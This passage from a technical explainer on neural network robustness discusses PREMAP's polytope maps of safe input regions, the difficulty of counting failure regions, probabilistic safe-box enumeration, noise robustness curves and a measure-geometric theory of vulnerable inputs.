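PREMAP uses the tree search of branch and bound with a different aim. A verifier adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to raise the lowest value of the bound, whereas PREMAP adjusts them to enlarge the safe polytope. Computing a polytope's volume exactly is slow, so PREMAP estimates it by counting how many random points fall inside. It then splits the part with the largest gap between the estimated safe volume and the volume already proved safe. Like a verifier, it can split either an input range or an unsettled ReLU. Users can stop it at any time, because every polytope it has found is valid.

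### How much of the safe region the polytopes cover

Zhang and colleagues first compared PREMAP with an exact method on a network that chooses one of four parking spaces and has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. On average, the exact method took 53 minutes and produced 13 polytopes for each space. PREMAP covered 94 per cent of the exact region with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. For networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, the exact method took an average of 106 minutes and PREMAP 11 seconds, with 91 per cent coverage.

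They then mapped the safe changes to a handwritten digit for a network with six layers of 100 neurons. The program stopped once it had covered 75 per cent of the safe volume or reached a limit on the number of splits:

| Permitted changes | Pixels that vary | Polytopes | Share of safe volume covered, per cent | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.06 per pixel | 784 | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| Up to 0.07 per pixel | 784 | 40 | 76 | 29 |
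| Up to 0.09 per pixel | 784 | 563 | 75 | 366 |
| Any value, 3 × 3 patch in the centre | 9 | 1 | 100 | 3 |
| Any value, 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 | 678 | 43 | 514 |
| Any value, 7 × 7 patch in a corner | 49 | 7 | 86 | 6 |
| Any value, 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 56 | 954 | 21 | 677 |

The number of pixels that vary is a poor guide to how hard the failure set is to map. Mapping is harder when 16 central pixels can take any value than when all 784 pixels can change slightly, probably because more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive in the first case.

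The second row shows how much a map can add to a robust radius. A box of half-width 0.07 in 784 dimensions has about 10⁵² times the volume of a box of half-width 0.06. A proof that every change up to 0.06 is safe therefore covers almost none of the larger box, but 40 polytopes cover three quarters of its safe part.

Even when failures fill almost none of the volume of a box around an input, the network may still fail on small changes to that input, which matter most to someone defending against an attack. In 784 dimensions, 99.96 per cent of a box's volume lies outside a concentric box with 99 per cent of its width, so the network could fail everywhere in the smaller box and the failure share could still be close to zero.

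The polytopes are certain to contain no failures, but their coverage is estimated from random samples. For one digit with changes of up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN reached no answer in 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes with an estimated coverage of 100 per cent. This is strong evidence that failures are rare in that range, but a small pocket of them could lie in an uncovered gap that no sample hit.

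A follow-up, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), adds confidence intervals for the volume estimates. It also extends the method to convolutional networks, which the earlier version handled poorly because they have many nonlinear neurons.

### Why the number of polytopes is not the number of pieces

PREMAP returns what Zhang and colleagues call a disjoint union of polytopes, but neighbouring polytopes can share a boundary. In one of their examples, one polytope requires the second coordinate to be at least 0.5 and its neighbour requires it to be at most 0.5. In the running example, the four pentagons meet along the split lines and form one connected robust region. The four triangles of failures likewise form one diamond. Adding the second diamond would give eight triangles but only two separate failure regions.

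To count pieces, we would have to check which polytopes touch and group them accordingly. Each check is a linear program, and the 563 polytopes in the table above would need about 158,000 checks, one for each pair.

Even these groups can be misleading if the map is incomplete. After the first split in the running example, the two safe polytopes lie on either side of an uncovered strip from δ₁ = 0.3 to δ₁ = 0.7. They look like separate pieces, although safe paths above and below the diamond connect them. Incomplete maps still support some firm conclusions:

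- Two changes in the same group of safe polytopes belong to the same piece of the robust region.
- Two failures belong to different pieces of the failure set if they lie in different groups of the polytopes that cover all possible failures.
- A failure is enclosed if its group of covering polytopes does not touch the edge of B.

After the first split, the covering strip reaches the top and bottom of B, so we cannot tell whether the failure is enclosed. After the second, the strip shrinks to the diamond, so we can prove that the failure is enclosed. Zhang and colleagues report polytope counts but do not group the polytopes this way.

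### Exact counting

Mapping every failure is at least as hard as finding one, and counting failures exactly is believed to be much harder. *#DNN-Verification* is the problem of counting the inputs in a given set for which a network breaks a given requirement. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that it is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have turned to approximate counts with probabilistic bounds because of this difficulty.

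The proof translates 3-SAT puzzles into networks in a way that preserves the number of solutions. The margin built from a 3-SAT puzzle in the discussion of exact verification also preserves this number, because it reaches zero at exactly one point for each solution. Each of these points is a separate connected component of the failure set, so counting the components is as hard as counting the solutions. The failures in such a network have zero volume, however many solutions the puzzle has.

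### Listing boxes that are probably safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) studies how to list all the safe regions in an input set. Because this problem is #P-hard, the paper's method, ε-ProVe, gives a lower bound on the safe part that holds with a stated probability.

Suppose we draw 3,000 random points from a box and the network labels all of them correctly. If failures filled 0.1 per cent of the box or more, the chance of missing them every time would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. We can then list the box as at least 99.9 per cent safe, with 95 per cent confidence. If some points fail, we can split the box and test each half.

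The number of points needed per box does not depend on the number of coordinates, the size of the network or its activation functions, but it rises with the number of boxes listed. For 95 per cent confidence that all 100 boxes on a list meet the 99.9 per cent standard, each box needs about 7,600 points. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

A box on such a list can still contain failures, because this test guarantees only that they are probably rare. PREMAP, by contrast, guarantees that every change in a safe polytope is safe. The test's weaker guarantee may be enough for random sensor errors, but an attacker can search for the remaining 0.1 per cent.

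### Robustness curves

A curve can show how errors grow with the size of the input changes without mapping where the errors occur. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs in a data set and measure the network's mean squared error. They repeat this with fresh noise and record a level that the error stays below 95 per cent of the time. They then divide this level by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the amount of noise, measured relative to each input feature's spread.

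Small networks tested on five data sets all produced curves of error against noise that closely fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. With noise on every pixel, the error on handwritten digits doubled at a noise level of 0.15. The error on breast cancer diagnoses doubled at 0.30, and the error on heart disease diagnoses had not quite doubled at 1, the highest level tested.

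These curves record the size of the noise but almost nothing about the shape of the failure set. They combine all the inputs in a data set, so a few inputs with large failure regions can affect the curve as much as many inputs with small ones. For classifiers, the error also depends on the predicted probabilities, so it can rise without any predicted label changing.

Even if the curve covered a single input and counted only label changes as failures, it would not show how many pieces the failure set has. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate is equally likely to point in any direction, so the curve depends only on the share of perturbed inputs at each distance that are failures. If we cut the diamond into thin arcs centered on the unchanged input and rotated each arc around that input by a different angle, the failures would lie in many separate places, but the curve would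 stay the same.

Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index that rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so it does not measure how much the error grows. A network that predicts cancer death rates ranks as most robust, with an index of 0.99, although its error doubles at a noise level of only 0.055. The heart disease network has an index of 0.28.

### How the number of vulnerable inputs grows

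In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) studies a different curve, the *vulnerable mass*, which is the share of inputs whose robust radius is at most a given budget. Huang assumes that realistic inputs lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface within the input space. The radius can use any suitable measure of the size of a change, and the changes can be limited to those that a particular kind of attack can make.

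The main result describes how the vulnerable mass grows when the budget increases by a small amount t. Within a group of inputs that have the same local geometry, the growth is roughly proportional to t^γ, where

γ = (m − k)/β

Here k is the number of directions along the data surface in which the robust radius stays the same to a first approximation. In the remaining directions, the radius increases in proportion to the β-th power of the distance moved.

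In the running example with only the large diamond, suppose realistic inputs lie along the vertical line δ₁ = 0, so m is 1. For s between −0.3 and 0.3, the nearest failure to the input at height s is the diamond's left corner, at an ℓ2 distance of √(0.09 + s²). A budget of 0.34 therefore makes every input within 0.16 of the centre vulnerable. Around s = 0.16, the radius changes in proportion to small movements along the line, so k is 0, β is 1 and γ is 1. Raising the budget by 0.001 adds a stretch of vulnerable inputs about 0.002 long at each end, and raising it by 0.002 adds stretches about twice as long.

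The line behaves differently near its centre, s = 0, where the radius is about 0.3 + s²/0.6. To first order, the radius does not change in the only direction available, so k equals m, a case that the theory excludes. The vulnerable mass there grows with the square root of the budget above 0.3. A budget of 0.31 reaches inputs within 0.078 of the centre, and a budget of 0.34, which is four times as far above 0.3, only about doubles that distance.

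Even where the theory applies, exponents other than 1 can matter only at exceptional budgets. The vulnerable mass never falls as the budget rises, so by a theorem of Lebesgue its curve has a finite slope at almost every budget. An exponent below 1 would make the slope infinite, as the square-root growth does at 0.3, so it can occur only at rare budgets. An exponent above 1 makes the slope zero, so a group with such an exponent at almost every budget in a range could not account for a smooth increase there.

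The theory retains more information about shape than a noise curve does. It describes both the growth rate and the pattern that newly vulnerable inputs form around a given input as the scale shrinks. It also distinguishes whether a failure exists nearby from whether an attack can reach it, since an attack can lower its own loss without getting closer to a failure. However, these results depend on strong regularity assumptions, and Huang presents the theory as a framework for analysis, without an algorithm.

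It preserves the shape of the vulnerable inputs, which is different from the shape of the failures around one input. Huang's "escape components" are groups of inputs with the same local geometry and do not correspond to connected components of the failure set. If we replaced the diamond with an infinite wedge that had the same left corner and the same two left-hand sides, every input on the line up to 0.7 above or below the centre would keep its robust radius. The vulnerable mass among these inputs would so be the same at every budget, even though the diamond is enclosed and the wedge reaches the edge of B.
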